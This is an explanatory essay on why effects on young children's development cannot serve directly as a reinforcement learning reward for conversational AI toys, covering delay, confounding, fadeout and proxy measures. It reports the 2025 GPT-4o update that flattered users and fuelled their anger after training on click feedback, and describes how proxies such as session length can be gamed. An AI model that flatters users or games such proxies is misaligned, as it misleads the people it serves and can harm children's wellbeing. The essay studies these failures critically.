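# Why effects on children's development cannot serve directly as a reward signal

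## What a reward signal requires and what counts as development

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. Each action receives a number, called the reward signal, and training makes actions with high numbers more likely. For a system that talks to young children, teaches them or soothes them, the most important thing to score is presumably whether using it improves the child's development. That effect cannot serve directly as the reward because it takes years to show, everything else in the child's life also influences development, and the effect can't be attributed to any single reply. Developers have to reward something they can measure sooner, so it matters how well that substitute tracks development.

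Suppose a child plays with a talking bear from age three to age six (the bear and the figures here are invented). They have about 20 exchanges on a typical day, each made up of one turn by the child and one reply by the bear, or about 21,900 over the three years (20 × 365 × 3). One afternoon the child says that a block tower has fallen down. The bear could offer comfort, ask how tall the tower was, suggest building it again or change the subject. The manufacturer would like to reward whichever reply does the child the most good in the long run.

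Real toys come close to this. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing market of toys, from companies such as Curio and Miko, that hold open-ended spoken conversations, remember earlier ones and adjust their replies to the child. The toys run on large language models much like those behind chatbots for adults. In one of the first studies of their effects, researchers filmed 14 children with a Curio toy at London children's centres. The University of Cambridge's summary of the study, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, notes that hardly anyone has studied what such toys do to early development. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) also calls research on children's interactions with these toys limited.

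### How a reward changes a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the mechanism with a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, here at each temperature. The rule starts out random, and the temperature swings. Over many trials, training makes the actions that tended to bring reward more likely, and the thermostat ends up with a rule like "on below 70, off otherwise".

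Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula allows a late reward. A designer could set γ to 1, give the bear zero for the first 21,899 exchanges, and attach the child's test score at age six to the last one. That reward is well defined, but hardly anything could learn from it.

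Chat models can already produce fluent text before training with a reward signal begins. The classic way to do this training scores each reply by itself. Developers first teach the model to answer questions by showing it examples. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward signal.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from each pair which reply a person had ranked higher. The gap between two replies' scores is the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. People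 should prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time.

The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The score did not depend on what the user did next or how the user was doing three years later. The scores were also a fairly rough guide to what people like. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

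Leading developers now do much more than this. Lambert treats human feedback as one stage among several, alongside rewards for results that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one long episode. Neither change helps the bear's manufacturer much, because no program can verify whether a remark about a fallen tower did a child any good, and even the longest conversation ends the same day, too soon to show its effects on the child's development.

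### What counts as development

A developmental outcome is a lasting change in what a child can do or how the child copes. There are many such outcomes. Attanasio (2024), in *Understanding Early Childhood Development and Its Importance*, describes development as a process in which different skills influence one another over time and lead to different adult outcomes. So a manufacturer who wanted to reward "development" would first have to decide which part of it to reward.

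Language is the most familiar part of children's development. In *Impacts 2 years after a scalable early childhood development intervention*, Andrew, Attanasio and colleagues (2018) followed up children in Colombia from a programme that encouraged more stimulating play and talk at home. The programme had earlier improved the children's cognition and receptive language, meaning how much speech they understood.

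Self-regulation is harder to measure. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* describes the usual approach, in which an observer rates how well a child pays attention, sticks with tasks and holds back inappropriate behaviour. Such ratings can predict outcomes decades later. In *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life*, Daly, Egan and colleagues (2016) used teachers' ratings of self-control between ages 7 and 11 for 21,132 people in two British cohorts. Researchers tracked whether these people smoked up to age 42 in one cohort and 55 in the other. This correlation doesn't establish that a toy which raised a child's self-control would make that child less likely to smoke as an adult.

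For relationships, Attanasio describes a Colombian experiment that began in 1993–94 with underweight and premature babies. Mothers in the programme held their newborns skin to skin, breastfed often and left hospital early. Twenty years later, the programme had affected the children's socioemotional skills as adults and their involvement in violent episodes. Attanasio and co-workers attribute these effects to the parents' stronger attachment in the first year. A talking toy might also affect attachment, for better or worse, but a vocabulary test would not detect it.

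Some studies follow children well into adult life. In *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years*, Walker, Chang and colleagues (2021) followed up a randomised trial in Jamaica whose participants had joined as stunted children aged 9 to 24 months. They assessed 95 of the 127 participants, at an average age of almost 32, on measures including IQ and executive function (the mental skills behind planning and self-control). *Enhancing Child Development in Oman*, a review that cites the Jamaican work second-hand, reports that the programme group's wages were 43% higher than the control group's.

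Which outcomes are worth measuring also depends on the child's age. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) sorts the risks of AI companions by life stage. For emotional dependence, for example, the concern is how the child handles separation from the companion at ages three to six, and intimacy in adolescence. A reward based on how the child handles separation would have to change as the child grew up.

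Researchers compare effects on such different measures by stating them in standard deviations (SD). The SD is the usual spread of scores among children; on a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of children fall within one SD of the average. An effect in SD is the gap between two groups' averages divided by that spread. *Psychosocial stimulation interventions for children with severe acute malnutrition*, a review, reports that fourteen years after leaving hospital, children who had received a stimulation programme had an average IQ of 65 (SD 12.4), while the control group averaged 56 (SD 9.4). The gap is 9 points and the spread within the groups is about 11, which gives roughly 0.8 SD. On a bell curve, that would put the average child in the programme above nearly 80% of the control group. The result depends on whose spread a study divides by. Test makers scale IQ to have an SD of 15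 in the general population, and dividing the same 9 points by 15 gives only 0.6 SD.

*Pediatric social robotics in ASD*, a review of robots for autistic children, offers a closer comparison to the bear. It cites an effect of 0.35 SD on communication skills, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.61. An effect at the low end of that range would be hard to notice in any one child. The figure also comes from robot-based interventions for a clinical group, so it is weak evidence of what a toy in a bedroom would do.

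### What a usable reward needs

A number can train the bear well only if four things are true of it:

1. It arrives soon enough to train on.
2. It reflects the bear's own effect, and not whatever else was happening to the child.
3. Training can credit it to particular actions, so that it is clear which replies to make more likely.
4. It still means the same thing once training pushes the policy to raise it.

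Contractors can rate single replies in minutes rather than years. They rank several replies to the same prompt, which isolates the system's effect because only the reply varies. Each score applies to one reply, so it is clear which reply to credit. Nobody can make the same comparison for a child's development, because it would require giving the same three-year-old four different answers about the tower and seeing how the child developed after each one.

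Development meets none of those three requirements. A score at age six comes three years after the first exchange, and by then the manufacturer will probably have replaced the model inside the bear several times. (OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it.) The score also reflects parents, siblings, preschool, illness and sleep. And it is one number for 21,900 exchanges, so it can't show that the tower reply helped. Measuring that reply's effect would take a trial with an unmanageable number of children.

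Some of these failures can be fixed while others remain, which is the main reason not to overstate the claim. Suppose the manufacturer randomly gives one version of the bear to a thousand children and another version to a thousand more. If the groups' average language scores at age six differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the bears. Random assignment rules out parents and preschools as the explanation, so the manufacturer could use the result to decide which version to keep selling. The result would still come three years late and would not show which replies made the difference. Such evidence is valuable for choosing between whole policies, but reinforcement learning needs scores for far more than two alternatives.

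A designer could instead reward a proxy, meaning any measure used in place of the developmental outcome. Smiles and session length are available within minutes and can be tied to a particular stretch of talk. But proxies tend to fail the remaining requirement, that the measure keep its meaning under training, because training reinforces whatever raises the measure, whether or not it improves what the measure is supposed to track. Even the thermostat would fail this requirement if it could warm its own thermometer, since it could then get full reward in a cold room.

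OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case at full scale. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal looked sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company blames several changes in combination, so the clicks were probably not the whole cause, but they became a less reliable sign of quality once they were used for training.

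The gap between a good score and a good reply may be wider with small children. In the Cambridge study, a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad". The toy misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot" and that they should keep the fun going. The researchers thought this may have signalled to the child that the sadness didn't matter. If the child had carried on chatting, the reply would still have scored well under a reward for session length.

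*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) makes the general version of this complaint about chat models. It uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to later effects. It argues that a reply that saves effort or soothes someone can be fine by itself and earn a high rating, while thousands of such replies leave the person less practised at thinking a problem through or less tolerant of friction with other people. Ratings of individual replies don't capture this effect because no single reply causes it.

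They also explain why developers don't train on the later effects. Diary studies and panels that follow people for years are hard to run at scale. Long-run outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours because many other things influence users at the same time. And the findings usually arrive after the model has been built, too late to shape its training. These are much the same problems of delay, outside influences and credit as in the case of the bear.

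Denton and colleagues' paper is a perspective, and they did not train models on short-term and long-term signals to compare the results. The studies they draw on mostly concern adults, students and adolescents. Applying the argument to a three-year-old is an extrapolation, though a natural one, because a three-year-old is forming the capacities that an adult might lose. The evidence is also mixed. Some of the work they cite found that carefully designed AI tutoring supported learning, and some found that companions reduced loneliness. The argument therefore establishes that the ratings would not reveal harm from training on immediate satisfaction, but not that such training will harm users.

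As a remedy, they want new infrastructure to convert long-term evidence into objectives that developers can train on at scale. That would help with the delay, but any such objective would still be a proxy, available during training when the outcome itself is not. It would probably be a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but a policy trained to raise it could still do so without benefiting the child.

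## Developmental outcomes arrive years later and change with the date of measurement

Without a proxy, the manufacturer would have to wait for the real outcome. It would also have to decide when to measure, because a programme can look good when children are five, useless at six and harmful at twelve.

### What delay does to training

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produces replies, the replies receive rewards, and training adjusts the policy. A round can take minutes if a reward model scores the replies. If the reward is a language score at age six, each round takes three years, and a run of 500 rounds would take 1,500 years. Recruiting more children would make each round's result more precise but wouldn't shorten the run, because each round starts from the policy the previous round produced.

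The manufacturer could instead record every exchange from 2026 to 2029, test the children, and then train the next bear on all the results at once. But the recordings would contain no direct evidence about replies the 2026 bear never gave, and a newer language model would give many of those.

Developers often set the discount factor γ slightly below 1, which adds a smaller difficulty. At 0.999, the score at age six would count for about three ten-billionths of its full value in evaluating the first exchange. Setting γ to 1 would avoid this, but developers would still have to wait for the score.

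Outcomes such as finishing school take longer still. A child aged three in 2026 turns 18 in 2041. By then the manufacturer will probably have stopped selling the bear, so the result would describe a system no longer in use.

The child's surroundings will have changed too, and that can matter as much as the product. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) summarises two studies of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme for low-income families, that compared siblings who did and did not attend. The first found that, among children born between 1976 and 1986, those who attended did better as adults, even though their lead on test scores had faded. The second followed the same group for longer and found smaller benefits. Among children who attended more recently, it found mostly negative effects, including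 that they were less likely than their siblings to be working or studying. Parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not another, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, anyone who judged the newer programme by the older group's adult results might have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### How fast effects shrink

Most effects of educational programmes shrink after the programme ends, which makes waiting a year or two to measure them a poor compromise. Researchers call this shrinkage fadeout. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) measures how common it is, using trials from eight earlier meta-analyses on subjects ranging from preschool and phonics to risky behaviour among teenagers. It includes only randomised trials that assessed the same children when the programme ended and again at least six months later.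 The main analysis covers 87 comparisons between a programme and a control group, from 69 studies. The children's ages ranged from birth to 14, and the average programme lasted about seven months.

Persistence is the later effect divided by the effect at the end of the programme. If a programme raises maths scores by 0.30 SD and the effect a year later is 0.10 SD, persistence is 33% and fadeout is 67%. Both effects have to come from the same measure, because a change of test could otherwise look like fadeout. Watts and colleagues excluded 16 studies because of this requirement.

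The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end of the programme, 0.21 SD after six to twelve months and 0.07 SD after one to two years. So the typical programme seems to keep 70% of its effect or less than a quarter of it, depending on when researchers measure it. The comparison is rough because different studies report at different dates. Beyond two years the averages are about 0.10 SD, but few studies measure effects that late, and those that do tended to have larger initial effects.

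The choice between policies depends more on how much of the difference between their effects persists. Watts and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the effect after six to twelve months as 0.06 SD plus 0.46 times the initial effect. Suppose one version of the bear raises vocabulary by 0.40 SD and another by 0.20 SD. The line predicts later effects of about 0.24 and 0.15 SD, so the gap between the versions shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09 SD. The number of children a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting the later difference would take nearly five times as many children.

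This would be manageable if designers could predict which effects will last. The researchers tested twelve features, including the children's age, the length of the programme and whether it involved parents. Effects persisted at 33% for early childhood programmes and 56% for programmes aimed at older children. They persisted at 15% for broad programmes, which targeted both cognitive and social-emotional skills, and 49% for narrower ones. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests. At one to two years, effects persisted more for early childhood programmes than for those aimed at older children.

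Persistence varied a good deal from study to study, but the features explained little of the variation. Of 199 initial effects above 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later, and the researchers found nothing that linked them.

Gains in self-control or in getting on with others don't seem to last longer than gains in test scores, though many people hope they will. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2024) compared social-emotional and cognitive effects in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, a review of 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants. After six to twelve months, the two kinds of effect persisted at similar rates. After one to two years, cognitive effects had lasted slightly better, if anything. *Timing Matters*, a paper on reading progress, gives the review's persistence rates as 45% at the earlier date and 18% at the later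 one. The review drew on the same eight meta-analyses as Watts and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* reports on REDI, a programme tested in Head Start classrooms. The children's gains in vocabulary and early literacy faded once they started school, but the social and emotional benefits lasted to the end of elementary school. Someone who tracked only vocabulary scores would have missed these lasting benefits.

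Once the control group has caught up on a skill, the programme no longer makes any difference to that skill, even if the children who took part have forgotten nothing. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) argue this in response to the common objection that the other children have simply caught up. They point out that a control group shows where the children in the programme would have been without it. A bear that teaches letter names at four might put a child ahead until kindergarten teaches letters to everyone. A reward measured before school starts would favour that bear, but one measured at seven might show no benefit.

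Better schooling afterwards doesn't reliably prevent fadeout either. Bailey and colleagues cite one study in which Head Start's effects lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. They also cite an experiment in which the benefits of an effective teacher faded just as much when the next year's teacher was effective too.

### Effects that change sign

The effect of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme changed sign over time rather than only fading. The programme offers a school year of full-day classes to four-year-olds, mainly from low-income families. At 79 sites with more applicants than places, researchers put the applicants in random order, and staff offered places from the top of each list. In the main sample of 2,990 children, 1,852 received an offer and 1,138 went on a waiting list. The researchers followed all of them through state records and also tested a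 subgroup of 1,076 children individually each year up to third grade.

In *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, Lipsey, Farran and Hofer (2015) reported that, within the subgroup, children in the programme were 0.32 SD ahead on a combined score for literacy, language and maths at the end of the pre-kindergarten year. By the end of kindergarten the lead had gone, and in second grade these children were behind on most tests.

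An independent analysis, *A Reanalysis of the Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, compared children who were offered a place with children who were not. This comparison gives smaller effects because some families turned the offer down and some children on the waiting list got in, but it keeps all the protection against selection bias that the random order provides. The table combines the reanalysis's figures for the individual tests with the state test results from Durkin and colleagues, which use the same comparison.

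| When | Test | Effect of an offer |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-kindergarten (age 4–5) | Individual tests | +0.16 SD |
| Kindergarten (age 5–6) | Individual tests | about 0 |
| Second grade (age 7–8) | Individual tests | −0.09 SD |
| Third grade (age 8–9) | Individual tests | −0.05 SD |
| Third grade (age 8–9) | State tests | reading −0.06, maths −0.12, science −0.10 SD |
| Sixth grade (age 11–12) | New state tests | English −0.13, maths −0.18, science −0.13 SD |

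Chance could explain some of the losses in the middle of the table, but it is unlikely to explain the three in sixth grade. For children who attended, Durkin and colleagues put the sixth-grade loss at about 0.24 SD in English and 0.33 SD in maths. By then, 27% of the children with an offer had a disciplinary offence on record, compared with 23% of the others. Teachers' ratings reversed much sooner. Kindergarten teachers rated the programme's children as better prepared than their classmates in the autumn, but first-grade teachers rated them as less well prepared about eighteen months later.

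If the bear produced the same pattern, a reward based on tests at age five would strengthen the policy and one based on tests at age twelve would weaken it, even though both rewards would be based on a sound randomised trial of the same children.

Nobody knows why the Tennessee effects turned negative. Durkin and colleagues suggest that classes concentrated on skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters, and neglected open-ended ones such as vocabulary and reasoning. But *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that gains in open-ended skills last longer. A focus on letters would also explain why the children lost their lead better than it would explain why they fell behind. Another suggestion is that adults have to control a room of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children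 get little practice at controlling themselves. The reversal may be unusual. When Durkin and colleagues published, the Tennessee study was the only randomised trial of a statewide programme, and the only long-term evaluation of such a programme to find lasting harm.

Boston's public preschool seems to show the opposite pattern. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used random assignment to compare children who did and did not get a year of preschool there. The groups did not differ on elementary school tests or in how many children needed special education, but the preschool group went further in education as adults. Another Boston study, summarised by Durkin and colleagues, used admissions lotteries, followed children only to third grade, and found no effect on English or maths. That is less surprising given that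 72% of its comparison children attended a different Boston pre-kindergarten and another 24% went to some other preschool. Even so, results up to third grade would have given little reason to expect a benefit in adulthood.

Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment from the 1980s, randomly assigned pupils to classes in the first years of school. Hart and colleagues cite an analysis in which the test-score gains from a better class faded but the pupils still did better as adults.

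The Perry Preschool Project, which ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967, is a well-known example. The programme raised children's IQ, but the effect had shrunk to about zero by third grade. As adults, the participants had higher earnings, more employment and lower crime rates than the control group. A reward based on IQ at age nine would not have reflected these later benefits.

Perry's results are less certain than their fame suggests. Analyses have used samples of only 60 to 120 people, and one reanalysis found weak support for the much-cited drop in crime among boys. The fadeout also depends on the test used. Bailey and colleagues point out that effects on achievement tests, unlike those on IQ, remained noticeable throughout childhood and adolescence.

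Effects that fade after a programme ends don't usually appear to rebound strongly in adulthood. Hart and colleagues collected results from 29 American programmes that measured effects both at the end of the programme and in adulthood. Averaged by programme, the effect was 0.14 SD at the end, 0.07 SD after six to twelve months, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. The adult effects were therefore about as large as the earlier, faded effects.

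The effect may seem to come back partly because the units change. In these data, an effect of 0.05 SD corresponds to about one point on a cognitive test, or to a rise of about three percentage points in college enrollment. The enrollment gain sounds much more impressive, although the two effects are statistically the same size.

### The same trait needs different tests

All these comparisons depend on measuring the same thing at different ages, but children outgrow tests quickly. For the individual tests in Tennessee, Lipsey and colleagues used eight tests from the Woodcock-Johnson, a standard battery, but gave only six in the pre-kindergarten year. They could not give the reading comprehension and written calculation tests until kindergarten.

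A test's content can change with the child's age even when its name stays the same. The spelling test begins with drawing lines and tracing, then moves on to writing letters and finally to spelling words that the tester says aloud. A four-year-old and a nine-year-old who both have a "spelling" score have mostly done different tasks.

Tennessee's own tests begin only in third grade, and the state replaced them in 2015–16. Problems with the changeover meant that one group of children lost their fourth-grade scores and the other lost their fifth-grade scores. Children in the control group averaged 760 in maths on the old third-grade test and 324 on the new sixth-grade test, but the two scales are unrelated, so the lower number doesn't mean they got worse at maths. Researchers therefore express the gap between groups in standard deviations at each age, which shows how far apart the groups are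 but not how much any child has learned.

The SD also changes as children grow, which can produce fadeout by itself. Suppose the bear gives children a lead of 100 words that never shrinks (the figures here are invented). If the SD of vocabulary is 250 words at age three and 2,000 words at age ten, the effect falls from 0.4 SD to 0.05 SD. Whether that counts as fadeout depends on whether the manufacturer cares about the words themselves or about the child's position among other children.

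Behaviour is even harder to compare across ages, because one underlying trait can show up as different behaviour as a child grows. Psychologists call this heterotypic continuity. A three-year-old with good self-control might wait for a turn on the slide, and a ten-year-old might finish homework without a reminder. The raters usually change as well. The Tennessee teachers who disagreed about the programme's children were different people, rating them in different grades.

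A reward that ran from age three to age ten would therefore have to switch tests several times, and each switch would change what the bear was trained to improve. The designer would have to assume that the tests measured the same trait. Scores from children who had never used the bear could show whether the tests are normally correlated, but not whether a gain the bear produced on one test would carry over to the next.

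### Early effects as a rough guide

A reasonable objection is that early effects can be useful without being perfect predictors. Programmes with larger effects at the end tend to have larger effects a year later, and Bailey and colleagues found no other strong and consistent predictor. They think that choosing between two otherwise identical programmes by their test results at the end may be the best anyone can do for now. That seems right, and it applies to toys too. A version of the bear that taught children nothing in its first six months would be unlikely to benefit them in the long run.

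A programme's effect at its end is a much rougher guide to its effects over longer periods. Across the 29 programmes, those with effects 0.10 SD larger at the end had effects only about 0.013 SD larger in adulthood, and the data are also consistent with no relationship. Without Perry, which had the largest effects at both dates, the figure falls to 0.004 SD. Effects measured one to two years after the end seemed to predict adult effects better, though only 13 programmes had these measurements. Waiting may therefore improve the forecast, but it would add a year or two to every round of training.

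A rough guide can help a manufacturer drop a version of the bear that is clearly worse than the rest, but reinforcement learning has to make much finer distinctions because each round changes the policy only slightly. If one round improved children's vocabulary by 0.02 SD at the end of the programme, the expected gain in adulthood would be under 0.003 SD at the rate Hart and colleagues found. No feasible trial could distinguish that gain from zero or from a small loss.

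## Separating the system's effect from the rest of a child's life

If the manufacturer did wait until 2029, it would have a log of every exchange and a test score for every child at age six. Even if the logs and tests were perfect, comparing the scores of heavy and light users could give the wrong answer about whether the bear helps, because children who talk to it for hours differ in other ways from children who leave it in a cupboard.

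### How a toy with no effect can look harmful

In an example with invented figures, half of 1,000 children are easily upset and half are calm. The bear has no effect on any child's development. Easily upset children turn to it more, so 80% of them use it heavily, compared with 20% of the calm children. They also score 0.5 SD lower on self-regulation at age six, with or without the bear.

| | Easily upset | Calm | Share easily upset |
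|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Light users | 100 | 400 | 20% |

If calm children average 0 and easily upset children average −0.5 SD, heavy users average 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40 SD and light users average 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 SD. Heavy users therefore score 0.30 SD lower, even though the bear had no effect. This difference is as large as the average effect that Watts and colleagues found at the end of educational programmes.

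Being easily upset is a confounder, meaning it affects both how a child uses the system and how the child develops. A larger sample wouldn't remove its influence. With a million children, the manufacturer's estimate of 0.30 SD would be very precise but still wrong. The confounder can even hide a benefit. If heavy use raised self-regulation by 0.20 SD, heavy users would still score 0.10 SD below light users.

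A reward based on these logs could discourage helpful replies. If the bear comforts children who sound upset, most comforting replies will go to easily upset children, who tend to score lower at six whatever the bear does. Training on the joined data would then make comforting replies less likely, even if they helped those children.

The usual remedy is to compare children of similar temperament. Heavy and light users both average −0.5 SD among easily upset children and 0 among calm children, so the false effect disappears. But this works only if the manufacturer knows which children are easily upset. Suppose it relies on a questionnaire that sorts 80% of children correctly. Among children labelled easily upset, 94% of heavy users really are (320 of 340), compared with 50% of light users (80 of 160). That difference of 44 percentage points, times 0.5 SD, leaves a false effect of 0.22 SD,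 and the result is the same among children labelled calm. Adjusting for a fairly good measure of temperament would therefore remove only about a quarter of the error. Temperament is also only one of many confounders, since parents' working hours, illness and the number of siblings could all affect both use and development.

### Soothing devices and lonely teenagers

In a study published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, and colleagues examined a real version of this problem, with phones and tablets instead of a bear. Mostafavi summarises the study for the university in *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*. The study included 422 parents and 422 children aged three to five, with follow-ups after three and six months. Parents reported how often they used a device to calm their child and how emotionally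 reactive the child was, as shown by signs such as rapid shifts between sadness and excitement.

More frequent use of devices to calm children was associated with more reactivity, especially in boys and in children who were already impulsive or reacted intensely. The review *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* reports that in such children, calming with devices predicted later reactivity, and reactivity predicted later calming with devices.

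A child's distress and tablet use could plausibly each increase the other. A parent with a screaming child has more reason to reach for a tablet. Radesky suggests that the relief then rewards both parent and child, so the habit grows and the child gets less practice at calming down in other ways. A toy trained with a reward for stopping tears might reinforce the same cycle.

The study can't establish that this is what happened, though. The same parents reported on the devices and on the behaviour, and a parent having a hard month might both hand over the tablet more often and judge the child's moods more harshly. A new baby or a family illness could also affect both. The researchers did not assign anyone to use devices more or less. They collected the data between August 2018 and January 2020, so the results concern ordinary phones and tablets rather than toys that hold conversations.

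*Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024), a similar study, shows how thoroughly researchers can adjust for other influences. They surveyed 265 Canadian parents twice, a year apart, starting when the children were about three and a half. Their model used each child's earlier anger and the parent's earlier use of devices to calm the child to predict both the child's later anger and the parent's later use of devices for calming. It also adjusted for family income, parents' education, parenting stress and the child's total screen time.

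Among children who started out equally angry, those whose parents regularly calmed them with devices scored 0.30 points higher on a seven-point anger scale a year later, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Early anger also tended to predict more use of devices for calming, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.094).

Konok and colleagues conclude that calming children with devices hinders self-regulation, but their study design does not support so strong a claim. Parents supplied all the answers, and only one question measured device use for calming. The first survey took place during a COVID-19 lockdown. Families who dropped out before the second survey seem to have been more likely to use devices for calming (52%, compared with 38% of those who stayed).

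Other studies disagree about which children are affected, or whether any are. Konok and colleagues cite earlier work in which calming with devices predicted more negative emotion only in children who initially showed little of it. The review cites a study that found no link between using devices to regulate emotions during lockdowns and children's later behaviour problems. Findings this inconsistent are a poor basis for calculating a reward, though the evidence overall is still a good reason to worry about soothing toys.

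With a single survey, even the direction is unknown. In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the typical country, about a third had used AI as a companion or friend, and these young people reported more loneliness. Pplware, in *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, reports that their odds of high loneliness were about 70% higher after adjustment for other factors. (If 25% of the others were very lonely, odds 70% higher would mean about 36%.)

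The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to use AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. They surveyed everyone only once, so their data don't show which came first. They also used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026).

An experiment can find an effect in the opposite direction. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* describes one by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, with about 1,100 online participants. Those who used a companion app reported that their loneliness fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale over a week. The benefit may not last. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for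 a year and found fairly clearly that chatbots don't make people less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Lonely people may seek out chatbots, feel better for a while and end the year no less lonely. A manufacturer with only a survey like Gallup's couldn't tell whether this had happened or the chatbots had caused the loneliness.

### When the toy changes the child who uses it

In the example with 1,000 children, temperament never changed. In practice, the bear adapts to the child, and its replies may change the child and the parents. Those changes then affect how much the child uses the bear.

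Suppose a three-year-old cries at bedtime and the bear learns that a story settles her. After some months she cries less. Her relieved parents might start leaving her alone with the bear every evening, or might decide she no longer needs it. By the time she is four, the bear's earlier replies have partly shaped both her temperament and her use of the bear.

Adjusting for a child's temperament is much harder when earlier use of the system has already changed it. Suppose two groups of three-year-olds start out alike, and heavy use in the first year cuts the share who are easily upset at four from 50% to 30%. If easily upset four-year-olds score 0.5 SD lower at six than other children, that year of use raises the average score by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 SD. An analyst who compares only children with the same temperament at four will find no effect, because the whole benefit came from making children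 less easily upset.

Omitting temperament at age four from the analysis doesn't work either. Easily upset four-year-olds are likely to use the bear more in the second year, so the second year's use would look harmful for the same reason as before. The analyst therefore has to adjust for temperament at four when estimating the effect of the second year's use, but must not do so when estimating the effect of the first year's.

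Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with drugs, because doctors adjust the dose to the patient's condition and the dose then changes the condition. They have developed techniques called g-methods to deal with it. One of these gives each child a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a child with the same history would use the bear as much as this child did. In the first example, easily upset children had an 80% chance of being heavy users, so each easily upset heavy user counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 children. Calm children had a 20% chance, so each calm heavy user counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 400 easily upset heavy users then count as 500 children, and so do the 100 calm ones. The same weighting makes the light users half easily upset and half calm, and the false effect disappears.

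With repeated measurements, the analyst calculates a weight for each month, using only what happened before that month, and multiplies the weights together. The weights can therefore correct for which children use the bear in the second year without removing the effect the bear had in the first.

The method needs strong assumptions. The records must include, month by month, everything that influences both use and development. A bear's microphone would probably miss a parent losing a job, and no test of the data could confirm that nothing important was missing. Among children with similar histories, some must also use the bear heavily and others lightly. If every easily upset four-year-old used it heavily, the manufacturer would have no similar light users to compare them with.

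The estimated probabilities also have to be accurate, and their errors multiply across months. If the chances each month are 80% and 20%, as in the first example, a month in which the child's use was the less likely outcome makes that child count four times as much as a month with the more likely outcome would. A child with six of these unlikely months would count 4,096 times as much as a child with none, so a few unusual children could determine the result.

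Confounding is easier to deal with for the bear's replies than for the family's habits. The policy chooses a reply using only the inputs it receives, and the manufacturer can record those inputs along with the probability of each reply. A parent's job loss can affect the choice only through something the bear hears. So if the policy varies its replies in similar situations, the manufacturer can, at least in principle, correct for confounding of the replies.

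### Random assignment

The strongest objection is that the manufacturer needn't untangle these influences if it randomly chooses which families get the bear. In a large enough trial, the groups with and without the bear would be alike even in things nobody thought to measure. About half the children in each group would be easily upset, so both groups would be at about −0.25 SD if the bear had no effect. If the bear changed the children and their parents changed their behaviour in response, those changes would be part of the bear's effect and would need no adjustment.

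As in the reanalysis of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme, the comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether or not they used the bear. If the manufacturer instead compared heavy and light users within the group that received the bear, the false effect of 0.30 SD would reappear.

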